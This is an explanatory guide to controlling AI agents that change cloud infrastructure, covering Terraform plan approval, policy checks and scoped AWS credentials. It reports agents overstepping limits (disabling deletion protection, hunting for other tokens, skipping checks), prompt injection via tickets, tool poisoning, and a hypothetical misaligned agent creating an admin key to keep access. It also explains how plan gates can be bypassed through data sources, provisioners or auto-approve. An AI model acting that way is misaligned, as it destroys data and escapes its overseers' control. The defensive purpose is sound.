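# Reviewing the infrastructure actions of AI agents: plan approval, short-lived scoped credentials and destructive-action alerts

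## How AI agents change infrastructure and where a change can be stopped

Companies commonly rent the servers, networks and databases behind their software from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engineers create, change and delete these resources by sending requests to the provider. AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software, now send the same requests on engineers' behalf. AWS warns in its security guidance on agents that an agent can send thousands of requests in seconds, often with permissions meant for a human who would use judgement about what to delete.

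Three controls are meant to keep an agent from destroying something important. A person can review the planned change before it is made. The agent's credentials can be short-lived and cover only certain operations. An alert can notify a person when something is being deleted.

Suppose a shop keeps two databases in one AWS account: orders-prod, which holds customers' real orders, and orders-staging, an old copy for testing. An engineer asks an agent to delete orders-staging. An action's blast radius is everything it can damage. Here that is only the old test copy if the agent deletes the right database, but it is the shop's real orders if the agent deletes orders-prod by mistake.

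### Infrastructure as code

Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files and use a tool to make the real ones match. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and HashiCorp's Terraform is a well-known tool for it. The shop's files, called its configuration, would have one block of text for each database, listing its size and settings.

Terraform uses a state file to record which real resource each configuration block stands for, because the block itself does not identify it. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the file links a server called "foo" in the configuration to the AWS server with the ID i-abcd1234. Early prototypes used tags attached to the resources instead, which failed because not all resources or providers support tags. According to HashiCorp's *State*, the file is stored by default on the machine where Terraform runs,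 though the company recommends shared storage for teams. An agent that uses the wrong state file therefore works on the wrong real resources.

Before Terraform changes any resources, it computes an infrastructure plan, a list of what it would create, change and delete. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how Terraform reads the current condition of existing resources, compares the configuration with the state, and proposes actions that would make the real resources match the configuration. Planning alone changes nothing. Suppose the agent deletes the orders-staging block from the configuration. Terraform then finds a database in the state file that has no matching block, and plans to destroy it. The engineer should see one deletion in the plan, for orders-staging, and nothing about orders-prod.

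Terraform's apply command carries out a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, it normally computes a new plan, shows it and waits for approval. It skips the wait when run with the `-auto-approve` option. It also skips it when given a saved plan file, because passing the file counts as approval. An agent that can run the command can therefore avoid the approval prompt. A plan gate removes that choice through a rule, enforced outside the agent, that a plan must be approved before anyone applies it.

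HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes destroy as another name for apply in a mode that deletes every object the configuration manages, unless the user names a target. A HashiCorp tutorial notes that destroy does not delete resources missing from the state file. To remove a single resource, HashiCorp tells users to delete its block, remove any references to it and run apply. If one state file lists both of the shop's databases, using that procedure on orders-staging removes only that database, while a plain destroy also removes orders-prod.

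### Calling the provider directly

Terraform works by sending requests to the provider's programming interface, or API. An agent can send the same requests without Terraform, and providers have made this easy. AWS (2026) announced on 6 May that agents can call any of its APIs through a single tool in the AWS MCP Server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside services. According to the launch post, the tool can run more than 15,000 operations, all with the user's existing credentials. AWS also says that agents asked to build infrastructure tend to use the command line rather than AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tools, but it gives no figures and is promoting a remedy.

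The direct route has no infrastructure plan. The agent deletes a database by sending one request, which, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, needs only the database's name and either a name for a final snapshot (a last copy of the data) or an instruction to skip the snapshot. If the agent mistakenly names orders-prod instead of orders-staging, the request is just as valid. People using the AWS web console must type "delete me" before the deletion goes ahead, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, but the equivalent command has no such step.

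The agent may offer a task plan, which describes what it intends to do, and the engineer may approve it. Terraform computes an infrastructure plan from the configuration and the real resources, but the agent writes the task plan itself, and nothing ensures that the request that follows will match it.

Many agents can use both routes, and sometimes several versions of the direct one. AWS points out that a rule against deletions through its MCP server does not stop the same agent from using the developer's credentials to run the equivalent command in a shell, a general-purpose command window. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a gateway between agents and production systems, and makes the general point that a gateway protects a resource only if every route to the resource passes through it. Its list of routes to close includes remote sessions, subagents (helpers that an agent starts), administrative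 tools and inherited tokens.

### One deletion, from request to recovery

The removal of orders-staging passes through the same stages on either route, though on the direct one the approval stage may be empty.

1. The engineer makes the request in ordinary language: "Remove orders-staging, we don't need it."

2. The agent turns it into a proposed change. With Terraform this is an edited configuration and an infrastructure plan with one deletion. On the direct route it is a command.

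3. Someone approves the proposal, or nobody does. The plan gate acts here. For a direct command the nearest equivalent is a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow one command or tool call. The AI company Anthropic describes the default behaviour of its coding agent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026: Claude Code asks before it runs commands or modifies files. A classifier gate puts a model in the approver's place. Approval can also come loose from what happens next. In an example from He and Yu, an agent with permission to take a test machine out of service presents that permission with a production database machine as the target. They also describe two tasks that use one permission at the same time, and an agent that repeats an operation because the first response never arrived.

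4. The agent obtains a credential, the key or token that will accompany the request. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop usually takes whatever the developer has configured there, which, AWS observes, is often an administrator's or even a production role. A scoped credential permits only named operations on named resources, in this case deletion of orders-staging. A short-lived credential expires by itself, usually within minutes or hours. A credential broker goes further: it holds or issues the credentials and makes the approved call, so the agent never has them.

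5. The call reaches the provider, which checks what the credential permits. When a request comes through the MCP server, AWS explains, the server verifies the sender, marks the request as having come that way and forwards it to the database service, which applies the account's permission rules. This check is where a scoped credential does its work. A request to delete orders-prod fails even if a tired reviewer has approved it. With a broad credential the request succeeds, because the provider can verify who sent it but has no knowledge of what the engineer meant. One more obstacle may remain. AWS refuses to delete a database that has deletion protection, a setting it turns on by default for databases made in the web console. Anyone with permission to modify the database can turn it off with another command.

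6. The deletion takes effect. The database's status changes to "deleting", and AWS states that nobody can cancel or reverse the operation once it begins.

7. The provider writes an entry in its audit log, the record of who called which operation, on what and when. AWS's log is CloudTrail, and AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes fields for the requested action and for the time and origin of the request. An alert that works from this log picks out destructive calls, those that delete or overwrite something hard to restore, and notifies a person. By then the provider has already accepted the call. There may also be no entry to work from. The AWS launch post promises a complete record of calls, but the security guidance from AWS adds a condition: CloudTrail classes calls that arrive through the managed MCP servers as "data events" and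 captures them only if the customer has turned on logging for that class.

8. Someone tries to recover the data. By default, AWS takes a final snapshot unless the request skips it, and removes the automated backups unless the request keeps them. Snapshots that people made by hand survive. Failing those, AWS advises customers to contact its support team at once, since recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. That is a good deal weaker than delayed deletion, in which the customer can undo a deletion for a fixed period before the provider removes the data.

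### Why an agent deletes the wrong thing

Anthropic listed four causes of dangerous actions when it designed a classifier gate for Claude Code. In two of them, the agent is trying to do its job.

An agent shows overeager initiative when it understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, which includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. In another incident, an agent met an authentication error and searched configuration files and environment variables for other tokens without asking. In a third, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. In the shop's account, deletion protection might block the deletion of orders-staging. An overeager agent switches the protection off and tries again. This step looks like ordinary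 problem-solving because the engineer asked the agent to delete the database.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges the blast radius, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. AWS describes a hypothetical agent that studies storage costs, wrongly concludes that busy production data is unused and deletes it to save money. The shop's agent could make this kind of mistake by running destroy in a folder whose state file lists both databases. Similar names can also mislead an agent. One user in Anthropic's log said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which might have belonged to someone else.

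In prompt injection, an outside attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. He and Yu name incident tickets, logs and tool responses as carriers, all of which an infrastructure agent routinely reads. For example, someone might add a comment to the shop's removal ticket claiming that orders-prod is a duplicate and should also be removed. AWS describes a related attack, "tool poisoning", that doesn't require deceiving the model. An attacker tampers with an MCP server or one of its components, and the altered software uses the agent's credentials to perform operations the agent didn't request. A permission prompt that shows only the agent's request would not reveal those operations.

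The last cause on the list is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In another invented example, an agent removes orders-staging as asked but also creates an administrator key so that it keeps its access after the task ends. Anthropic, describing its own models, wrote in March 2026 that it did not see such misalignment in practice at that time, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

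Anthropic's response to all four causes is to block the action. But the cause matters a lot to someone choosing among the three controls. An agent that has made an honest mistake has no reason to avoid the plan gate, and a reviewer will probably be able to find the wrong name in the plan. An agent that is overeager, hijacked or misaligned may bypass the gate, and the damage it can do then depends on what access it can get from any credentials it finds. Anthropic publishes examples from its log but no count by cause, so a team cannot tell from the log which cause to expect most often.

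### Kinds of evidence

Vendor documentation shows what a control does when it is set up as intended, but not how often people set it up that way. Incident reports, such as those on the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, show that a failure can happen and often which control was missing. They don't give a failure rate, because hardly anyone writes up a deletion that a reviewer caught. Experiments with human reviewers can measure one by planting errors and counting how many people notice, although volunteers have less at stake than an engineer on call and fewer requests to review. Tests of software gates measure both missed dangers and false alarms on a fixed set of actions, but the company that built the gate often runs the test, and real agents may take actions outside that set. Usage data from working teams shows what people approve on an ordinary day, but usually not whether they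 were right to approve it. Interviews and surveys can explain why they approved it, as far as people remember and are willing to admit.

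## What a reviewed plan guarantees by design

A plan gate protects the shop only if Terraform carries out exactly the changes that a person approved. Terraform includes most of the parts needed for this, but the team has to assemble them, because anyone who can run the ordinary `apply` command can approve their own plan.

### How Terraform computes the list

After updating the state from the live resources, Terraform compares the configuration with the state. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, it creates a resource for each configuration block that has no entry in the state, and deletes the resource for each entry that has no block. If both exist but their settings differ, Terraform changes the resource in place if the provider's API allows it, and otherwise deletes the resource and creates a new one. An agent that edits a single setting on orders-prod may therefore be proposing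 to delete the database, and a reviewer could not tell this from the edit alone.

Suppose the shop keeps staging and production in separate folders, each with its own state file. The staging configuration has four blocks: the orders-staging database, a test server and two network settings. The agent deletes the database block. Terraform finds four entries in the state but only three matching blocks, so its summary reads "0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy".

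Suppose the agent has connected the staging folder to production's state file by mistake. That file lists 38 resources, including orders-prod, and none shares a name with a block in the staging configuration. Terraform therefore plans to delete all 38. It also finds three blocks with no entry in the state, so the summary reads "3 to add, 0 to change, 38 to destroy". The three additions are a warning too, because the test server and the network settings already exist.

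The agent made the same edit both times, and the edit was right. A colleague who reviews only the change to the configuration sees one deleted block in either case. Only the infrastructure plan reveals the mistake. (A mix-up over state files also preceded the deletion at DataTalks.Club.)

Whoever runs the command can also distort the plan with options. HashiCorp warns that `-refresh=false`, which skips reading live resources, can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. The `-target` option restricts the plan to chosen resources and whatever they depend on, and HashiCorp says to use it only in exceptional circumstances, such as recovering from mistakes. An agent might use either option to get past an error.

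### What the agent's own plan leaves open

The agent's task plan would also be the same with either state file: delete the block, run Terraform, check that the database is gone. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes agents that work from such plans. A planner, usually a strong language model, writes out all the steps, and an executor then carries them out one at a time. A verifier, which can be a person or another program, may inspect the steps before the executor begins.

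Because the planner finishes before the agent reads any outside material, an instruction hidden in a ticket cannot add a step to the plan. This gives some protection against prompt injection, but Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge that hidden text can still corrupt the data passed from one step to the next. Suppose the first step is to read the removal ticket and the second is to delete the database it names. An attacker who changes that name to orders-prod can get that database deleted without changing the plan, since the reviewer approved a deletion without knowing which database the ticket would name.

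Terraform computes the infrastructure plan after the agent has read the ticket and edited the configuration, so the plan would name orders-prod. A task plan is still useful to a reviewer because it gives the reason for a change, which Terraform has no access to.

### Saving a plan, and when Terraform refuses it

Running `terraform plan` with no options prints what HashiCorp calls a speculative plan, a preview that cannot be applied. Adding the `-out` option also saves the plan to a file. Given that file, `terraform apply` performs the operations in it and accepts no additional planning options.

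Many teams attach a speculative plan to each pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before merging. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes this practice and says the pipeline should compute a new plan after the merge. A colleague who approves the pull request has therefore approved the code and seen only a forecast of its effect. If anything has changed in the meantime, the new plan may contain deletions that were not in the forecast.

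Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan that is out of date. In kansberry's HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a contributor called apparentlymart explained how Terraform decides this. Each version of the state has a lineage, an identifier that stays the same for the whole history of one state, and a serial, a number that goes up with every new version. Terraform copies both into the plan file and treats the plan as out of date if either differs from the latest state at apply time.

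Suppose the pipeline computes the shop's plan when the staging state has serial 41. Before anyone approves it, a colleague adds a second test server, which raises the serial to 42. Terraform then rejects the first plan, even though the new server is unrelated to orders-staging, and someone must compute and review a new one.

The lineage check stops a person from applying a plan for the staging state to the production state. It doesn't help if the agent used production's state file for both the plan and the apply, because then the lineage matches.

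Both markers are meant to catch accidents. HashiCorp's *Error uploading state* explains that when a remote store rejects a state file because its serial number is too low, the user can raise the number and upload the file again. An agent with write access to the stored state could upload the wrong file the same way.

### Building the gate

In the shop's gate, the agent can only propose changes. It edits the staging configuration and opens a pull request, but it has no credential that can change the shop's resources.

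An automated pipeline computes the plan on a machine that the agent cannot control. The engineers who set up the pipeline choose the options and match each state file to its folder, which already removes the most likely cause of the 38 deletions. The pipeline saves the plan to a file for the later steps.

HashiCorp describes some practical conditions for this. If planning and applying happen on different machines, the pipeline should archive the whole working directory and unpack it at the same path. Terraform reports an error if someone has upgraded it or its plugins between the two steps. But it cannot detect whether the credentials used for each step give access to the same account, which matters to a team that uses separate roles for planning and applying.

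The archive also needs protection, because the plan file contains the full configuration, the state and the input variables, and any passwords in them are readable. An agent that can download the file to write a summary for the reviewer can also read the passwords.

The next step is the policy check, a program that inspects the plan and can stop it. The command `terraform show -json` turns the saved plan file into structured text. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that this text has a list called `resource_changes`, in which each entry gives a resource's address (its name in the configuration), the planned actions, and the resource's settings before and after. A deletion has the action "delete", and a replacement has both "delete" and "create", in either order. A program that looks for "delete" therefore catches replacements too, and HashiCorp chose the format to allow this.

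The shop's rule could be this short Python program:

```python
import json, sys

plan = json.load(sys.stdin)
allowed = {"orders-staging"}   # a person enters this, not the agent

deletions = [
    r["change"] for r in plan.get("resource_changes", [])
    if "delete" in r["change"]["actions"]
]
names = {d["before"].get("identifier") for d in deletions}

if len(deletions) > 1 or not names <= allowed:
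    sys.exit("Blocked: unexpected deletions")
```

The program stops any plan with more than one deletion, including the one with 38. It also stops a plan whose only deletion is something other than orders-staging. It reads the name from the real database's settings because the address is only a label in the configuration, and a faulty state file can attach the label `orders_staging` to the real orders-prod.

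A simpler rule could use the totals that Terraform prints. A forum thread called *Terraform plan* shows them in machine-readable form, with separate counts of additions, changes and removals. Such a rule could distinguish 1 deletion from 38, but it couldn't distinguish deleting orders-staging from deleting orders-prod, because the totals don't include resource names.

The program lets through a change that turns off deletion protection on orders-prod, because that isn't a deletion. To catch it, the shop would need a second rule that compares the setting before and after the change. The program also blocks harmless work, such as replacing the test server, until a person adjusts it.

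The rule must be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 14 let users write policies and 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They distinguish fixed rules, which a program can check unambiguously, from instructions in ordinary language, which the agent reads and is supposed to follow. They compare relying on such instructions to asking the agent to promise to behave. A line in the agent's instruction file that forbids deleting production databases is one such instruction.

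After the policy check, a person other than the requester approves the plan. The engineer who asked for the removal may share the agent's mistake, such as believing that the folder uses the staging state. A colleague starts without that belief, but may not read the plan carefully. The colleague should read the output of `terraform show` for the saved file, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

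Terraform doesn't check who approves a plan, so the pipeline has to. This is harder when an agent works under its user's accounts. HashiCorp's *Security model* for its hosted service, HCP Terraform, explains that the service does not link its user accounts to those in the code repository. If the agent opens a pull request under the engineer's repository account and the engineer then approves the run in HCP Terraform, the service cannot detect that both accounts belong to the same person. Giving the agent its own account, and recording whom it works for, would let the pipeline check whether the approver is also the agent's user.

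Finally, the pipeline applies the saved file with `terraform apply -input=false tfplan`, and nobody else can apply it. If the pipeline's author forgets the file name, the command fails, because HashiCorp designed `-input=false` to treat a missing approval as a refusal. If the author adds `-auto-approve` to clear the error, Terraform computes a new plan and applies it without review.

### Tying the approval to one change

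A saved plan file fixes what Terraform will do, but the approval is a separate record, and a pipeline can match it with the wrong file. Suppose the pipeline computes a plan with one deletion. While that plan awaits approval, the agent adds another edit to the pull request, and the pipeline computes a second plan that also deletes the test server. The colleague reads the first plan and clicks "approve". If the pipeline then applies the latest plan, it deletes the test server even though the colleague never saw that deletion.

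To prevent this, HashiCorp says the pipeline can either carry enough information from the approval to the apply step to find the correct plan, or allow only one plan to wait at a time. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one, since applying any plan invalidates the others for the same state. For the other method, the shop could compute a hash of the plan file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. The approval would record the hash, and the pipeline would compute it again just before applying to check that it matches.

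An approval should also work only once. Terraform mostly ensures this for saved plans, because a successful apply that changes something raises the state's serial number, and Terraform then rejects the old plan file. The same happens if an apply fails after deleting one of several resources, so a retry needs a new plan and a new approval.

Terraform "actions" may be an exception. These are operations, such as calling a function, that don't create, change or delete a resource. Applying a plan that contains only an action might leave the state unchanged. According to apparentlymart, Terraform doesn't save a new version of the state when nothing in it has changed, so the serial would probably not prevent a second run. A pipeline that marks each approval as used doesn't depend on the serial.

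Direct calls to the provider have no serial. This allows the cases that He and Yu describe, in which an agent reuses a permission for another target or repeats a call after a lost response. Their KedgeFlow gateway has to supply the missing checks.

### What can change between approval and execution

The serial and lineage record what has happened to the state, so they don't change when someone edits a resource in the provider's web console. Suppose a colleague approves the removal of the orders-staging database on Friday, and over the weekend another team starts using it for a customer report. On Monday the state is unchanged, so Terraform accepts the plan and the report loses its data. A fresh plan would list the same deletion, because neither the configuration nor the state records who uses the database.

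HashiCorp advises teams to approve runs promptly and to prevent changes outside the pipeline. An expiry time on approvals would enforce prompt approval, which would shorten, but not eliminate, the period in which changes outside the pipeline can happen.

Terraform detects some differences from the plan during the apply. It halts if an expression in the configuration gives a different result than it gave during planning, as a contributor explains in the forum thread *Terraform, artifacts, and an incremental build pool*. A user ran into this in *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*, after removing one worker machine changed the contents of a file that the configuration used. The user wanted a workaround, but the error is useful for a plan gate because it keeps Terraform from making a change that differs from the approved one.

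HCP Terraform never applies a saved plan without confirmation, even in a workspace with automatic applies, and discards the plan if the state changes first, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*. These protections require version 1.6 or later of the Terraform command-line tool. The older workflow, described in the automation tutorial, uses a speculative plan followed by a separate apply run. HashiCorp warns that if the infrastructure has drifted in between, Terraform may make changes that nobody had the chance to review.

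### Counterparts in CloudFormation and Kubernetes

A change set in CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool, lists what CloudFormation would add, modify or remove in a group of resources, including which modifications require replacing the resource. A person can review the change set and then execute that same change set, so it can serve the same purpose as a saved Terraform plan.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, gives a weaker guarantee. In a server-side dry run, the server processes a request and runs its usual checks but doesn't store the result. `kubectl diff` uses this to show how the live objects would change. But the later `kubectl apply` is a separate request, and nothing links it to the reviewed diff. A team that wants a plan gate for Kubernetes has to build that link into its pipeline, for example by keeping the exact files that produced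 the diff and applying only those.

### Changes that are missing from the plan

Even a gate that works perfectly covers only the changes listed in the Terraform plan. If an agent deletes the orders-prod database by calling the provider directly, the next plan will include recreating it. The summary will read "1 to add", which looks harmless, but the new database will be empty.

Scripts are a less obvious gap, because a plan doesn't show what they will do. A Terraform configuration can include provisioners, which run commands when Terraform creates or deletes a resource. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* advises users to exhaust all alternatives first, because Terraform "cannot predictably model" what provisioners do. *Provisioners*, in the documentation for OpenTofu, an open-source offshoot of Terraform, explains that this is because a provisioner can in principle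 take any action. Suppose the agent adds a test server whose provisioner runs the AWS command to delete orders-prod. The plan contains one addition and no deletions, so the policy rule passes it. The command then runs on the pipeline's machine, with whatever access the pipeline has.

The shop could add a second policy rule that rejects any plan containing a provisioner, or sends it to a reviewer who reads the script. The rule can find provisioners because the structured version of the plan includes the configuration, where HashiCorp's format lists them for each resource. It would also need to search modules, which are reusable groups of blocks that a configuration can include. The rule still would not reveal what a script does if the script downloads its instructions from somewhere else.

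### Code that runs before anyone sees the plan

Planning changes no resources by itself, but it can run code. A configuration may contain data sources, which fetch information for other blocks to use. According to HashiCorp's *Data Sources*, Terraform reads a data source before it creates the plan if it already knows the values the query needs. One type, the external data source, gets its information by running a program. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Data external runs before resource proxmox_vm_qemu*, lethargosapatheia noticed that such a program ran before Terraform had created any machines, and a reply confirmed that Terraform evaluates data sources as early as possible.

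This matters because the agent writes the configuration. It could add an external data source whose program deletes orders-prod, and the program would run while the pipeline was still computing the plan, before the policy check and human review. An attacker could cause the same deletion by using prompt injection to get the agent to include a module that contains the program.

HCP Terraform runs plans and applies with the same access to variables, configuration and state, and both can execute arbitrary code. In its security model, HashiCorp therefore treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write, and says that the planning permission exists to prevent accidental runs. It also describes policy checks as guardrails, not a security boundary. By default, a pull request in a connected repository automatically starts a speculative plan, so an agent that can open a pull request may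 need no other permission to run code with this access.

Plan review protects much better against honest mistakes than against a hijacked or misaligned agent. An agent that has confused two state files won't try to hide a deletion in a data source. To guard against an agent that might, the team can run planning with read-only credentials and check the proposed configuration for external programs before Terraform processes it.

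### Values that Terraform fills in later

Some values don't exist when Terraform computes the plan. For example, AWS assigns an ID to a new server only after creating it, so Terraform shows "known after apply" instead of the ID. The structured plan marks these values under `after_unknown`.

Most of the values that a Terraform plan leaves unknown until it is applied don't matter to a reviewer, but some do. Suppose the agent proposes a new server and a firewall rule that lets the server's address reach orders-prod. The reviewer can see that the rule will admit one address but not which one, and Terraform will accept whatever address the provider returns. A policy rule could require known values for certain settings, such as the addresses that may reach a production database. The agent would then have to create the server in one plan and add the firewall rule in a second, where the reviewer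 could see the address.

A plan can also be incomplete as a whole. HashiCorp's format has a field called `complete`, which is false when at least one more round of planning and applying is expected. HashiCorp suggests that automation either start that round or prompt a person to start it. In a plan gate, the next round needs its own approval, because the reviewer of the first plan has not seen the changes in the next one.

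### When the state file is wrong

A plan's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the record it is based on. When a plan contains unexpected changes, HashiCorp tells users to compare the configuration, the live infrastructure and Terraform's records for differences. The problem is easy to spot in the plan with 38 deletions, because that number is so far from what the engineer asked for.

Other faults look more ordinary. If the state file is empty or missing, Terraform treats every block as new and proposes to create it again. The plan passes the shop's rule because it has no deletions. Applying the plan creates duplicates, which someone then has to delete without touching the originals.

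The worst case is a state file that attaches the label for orders-staging to the real orders-prod database. The plan's summary line, "1 to destroy", and the address are both what the reviewer expects, so a reviewer who stops at the summary would approve the deletion of orders-prod. Only the database's actual identifier shows the mistake, which is why the policy rule checks it.

### The `prevent_destroy` setting

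An engineer can protect a Terraform resource from deletion by adding `prevent_destroy = true` to its block. Terraform then rejects any plan that would delete the resource, including a plan to replace it. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource lifecycle*, a user adds the setting to a server and runs `terraform destroy`, and Terraform stops with the error "Instance cannot be destroyed".

However, the setting exists only in the configuration, not in the state file. If someone removes the resource block, the setting is removed too, and Terraform will then destroy the resource, according to HashiCorp's reference. Removing the block is the normal way to delete a single resource, so the setting doesn't prevent the deletion method an agent would most naturally use.

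`prevent_destroy` also fails to protect a resource when Terraform uses the wrong state file. Suppose the shop's engineers have added it to orders-prod in the production folder. The agent works in the staging folder, whose configuration has no block for orders-prod and so no `prevent_destroy` setting for it. When the agent connects that folder to production's state, Terraform finds 38 entries without blocks and no instruction to protect any of them.

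`prevent_destroy` stops a plain `destroy` in the correct folder, and it stops an edit that would replace the database. HashiCorp recommends using it sparingly because it also blocks legitimate replacements. If an engineer only wants Terraform to stop managing a database, Terraform 1.7 has a safer option, described in the forum thread *Prevent_destroy should be able to be silent*. The engineer can replace the database's block with a `removed` block that sets `destroy` to false. Terraform then stops tracking the database without deleting it, but later plans will no longer cover it.

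In the same thread, a contributor calls `prevent_destroy` a special case of automatic plan review. The shop can use the general version by adding orders-prod to a list of protected databases in the pipeline's policy check. If the agent deletes the block from the configuration, the name stays on the list and the pipeline rejects the plan.

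## What short-lived, scoped credentials guarantee by design

The provider checks the credential on every request, including requests that never appear in a plan and so bypass the plan gate.

Security guides tend to recommend limiting a credential's scope and lifetime together. The two limits protect against different things, and limiting scope protects far more against accidental deletion.

### How a pipeline gets a temporary credential

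The older method is to create an AWS key that works until someone deletes it and paste it into the pipeline's settings. With the newer method, the pipeline stores no AWS key. It authenticates each time it runs and receives a credential that soon expires.

In AWS, the permissions for this belong to a role, an identity that a person or program can take on for a limited time. AWS calls this "assuming" the role. A pipeline can do it through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch to another for a user or program. For the shop it would work like this:

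1. An engineer registers the service that runs the pipeline with AWS as an identity provider, and creates a role with a trust policy, which states who may assume it.
2. When a pipeline job starts, the service gives it a signed token that describes the job, including its repository and branch.
3. The job sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service (STS) and asks for the role.
4. STS checks the signature and compares the description with the trust policy.
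5. If both are in order, STS returns a temporary credential, and the job signs its requests with it.

These protections depend on which jobs the trust policy accepts. The shop's agent can open pull requests, which start pipeline jobs. If the policy accepts any job from the repository, a job running the agent's unreviewed code can assume the role that applies changes. The policy should accept only the job that runs after approval.

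According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a program can request a session lasting from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours. The default is 1 hour. A program that uses one role's credential to assume another role gets at most 1 hour. A request for more than the maximum fails, according to AWS's *AssumeRole*, so an agent cannot get a longer session by asking for one.

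An agent that runs on an AWS server doesn't need to request credentials. AWS gives the server temporary credentials for its role and automatically renews them before they expire. The agent therefore keeps its access for as long as it stays on that server, even though each credential is short-lived.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. The agent keeps this identity across tasks and normally has a minimal role. It receives extra permissions for a specific workflow and loses them automatically when the workflow ends.

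### How AWS combines policies

AWS refuses every request from a role unless a policy allows it. The role policy lists what the role may do, and three other kinds of policy can narrow that list:

- A session policy applies to one session. The program that assumes the role passes it along with the request.
- A permissions boundary is an upper limit that an administrator attaches to the role.
- Organisation policies set limits for whole AWS accounts or for the resources in them.

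AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes the result as an intersection, meaning that a request succeeds only if every one of these policies allows it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives the same rule for organisation policies. Any policy can also contain an explicit denial, which overrides every permission. As a formula:

```
allowed = (role policy ∩ session policy ∩ boundary ∩ organisation policies)
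          − explicit denials
```

If a role has no boundary or session policy, the missing one places no limit on its permissions. A session policy can never add a permission the role lacks, as AWS states in its comparison of credential types.

Suppose an engineer at the shop once wrote a role policy that allows the deletion of any database whose name begins with "orders-". That includes orders-prod. The other policies can still contain the mistake:

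| Request | Role policy: delete any "orders-" database | Session policy: delete orders-staging | Boundary: any database operation | Organisation policy: everything, but deny deletion of orders-prod | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete orders-staging | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Delete orders-prod | Allows | No permission | Allows | Explicit denial | Fails |
| Turn off deletion protection on orders-prod | No permission | No permission | Allows | Allows | Fails |
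| Create an administrator key | No permission | No permission | No permission | Allows | Fails |

Some resources, such as storage buckets and stored passwords, can have policies of their own, and these complicate the rule. A resource's policy can grant access directly to a particular role session. If both belong to the same account, AWS (2025) explains, that grant works even if the role policy, session policy and boundary don't include the permission. The formula then becomes:

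```
allowed = ((role policy ∩ session policy ∩ boundary) ∪ direct grants)
          ∩ organisation policies − explicit denials
```

The boundary and the session policy still limit a grant to the role as a whole rather than to a single session. An explicit denial overrides both types of grant.

In AWS's example, an employee called Nikhil has a boundary that doesn't mention the service that stores passwords, but he can still read a stored password if the policy on that password names him. In the shop, that password might be for the orders-prod database. An agent in Nikhil's position could log in and delete the database's tables, and AWS's permission rules wouldn't apply to those commands because they go directly to the database. Explicitly denying the agent permission to read production passwords would prevent this.

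### Separate roles for planning and applying

The shop's pipeline needs to read resources while it computes a plan and to delete one database when it applies the plan. Microsoft advises using different roles for reading and writing, and requiring extra approval for high-impact actions such as deletion. The planning role could have this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
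    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["rds:Describe*", "rds:ListTagsForResource", "ec2:Describe*"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-state/staging.tfstate"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets Terraform read the settings of databases, servers and networks. The second lets it read the staging state file and no other. If the agent has hidden a program in an external data source, that program runs with this read-only role and cannot delete anything through AWS. It can still read any passwords in the staging state file.

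The apply role is just as short:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:eu-west-1:111122223333:db:orders-staging"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "rds:DescribeDBInstances",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
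      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-state/staging.tfstate"
    }
  ]
}
```

Working versions of both would probably need a few more entries, for example to lock the state file or take a final snapshot.

The apply role has no permission to modify a database, so an agent cannot use it to turn off deletion protection on orders-prod. If orders-staging also has deletion protection, the approved deletion will fail until someone with another role turns the protection off. That is inconvenient, but it prevents an agent from removing the protection by itself.

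The role also protects orders-prod when a faulty state file labels it as orders-staging. AWS would refuse the deletion because the request has to name the real database.

### The plan with 38 deletions

With these two roles, Terraform would never produce the plan with 38 deletions. The agent has connected the staging folder to production's state file, which the planning role cannot read, so Terraform stops with an error.

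Suppose, however, that an engineer has given both roles access to every state file. Terraform then computes the plan, "3 to add, 0 to change, 38 to destroy", and a tired colleague approves it. Terraform sends AWS a separate request for each resource, which AWS evaluates individually. The apply role can delete only orders-staging, which is not among the 38 resources, so AWS refuses every deletion. It also refuses the three additions, because the role cannot create anything. The apply fails and production is unharmed.

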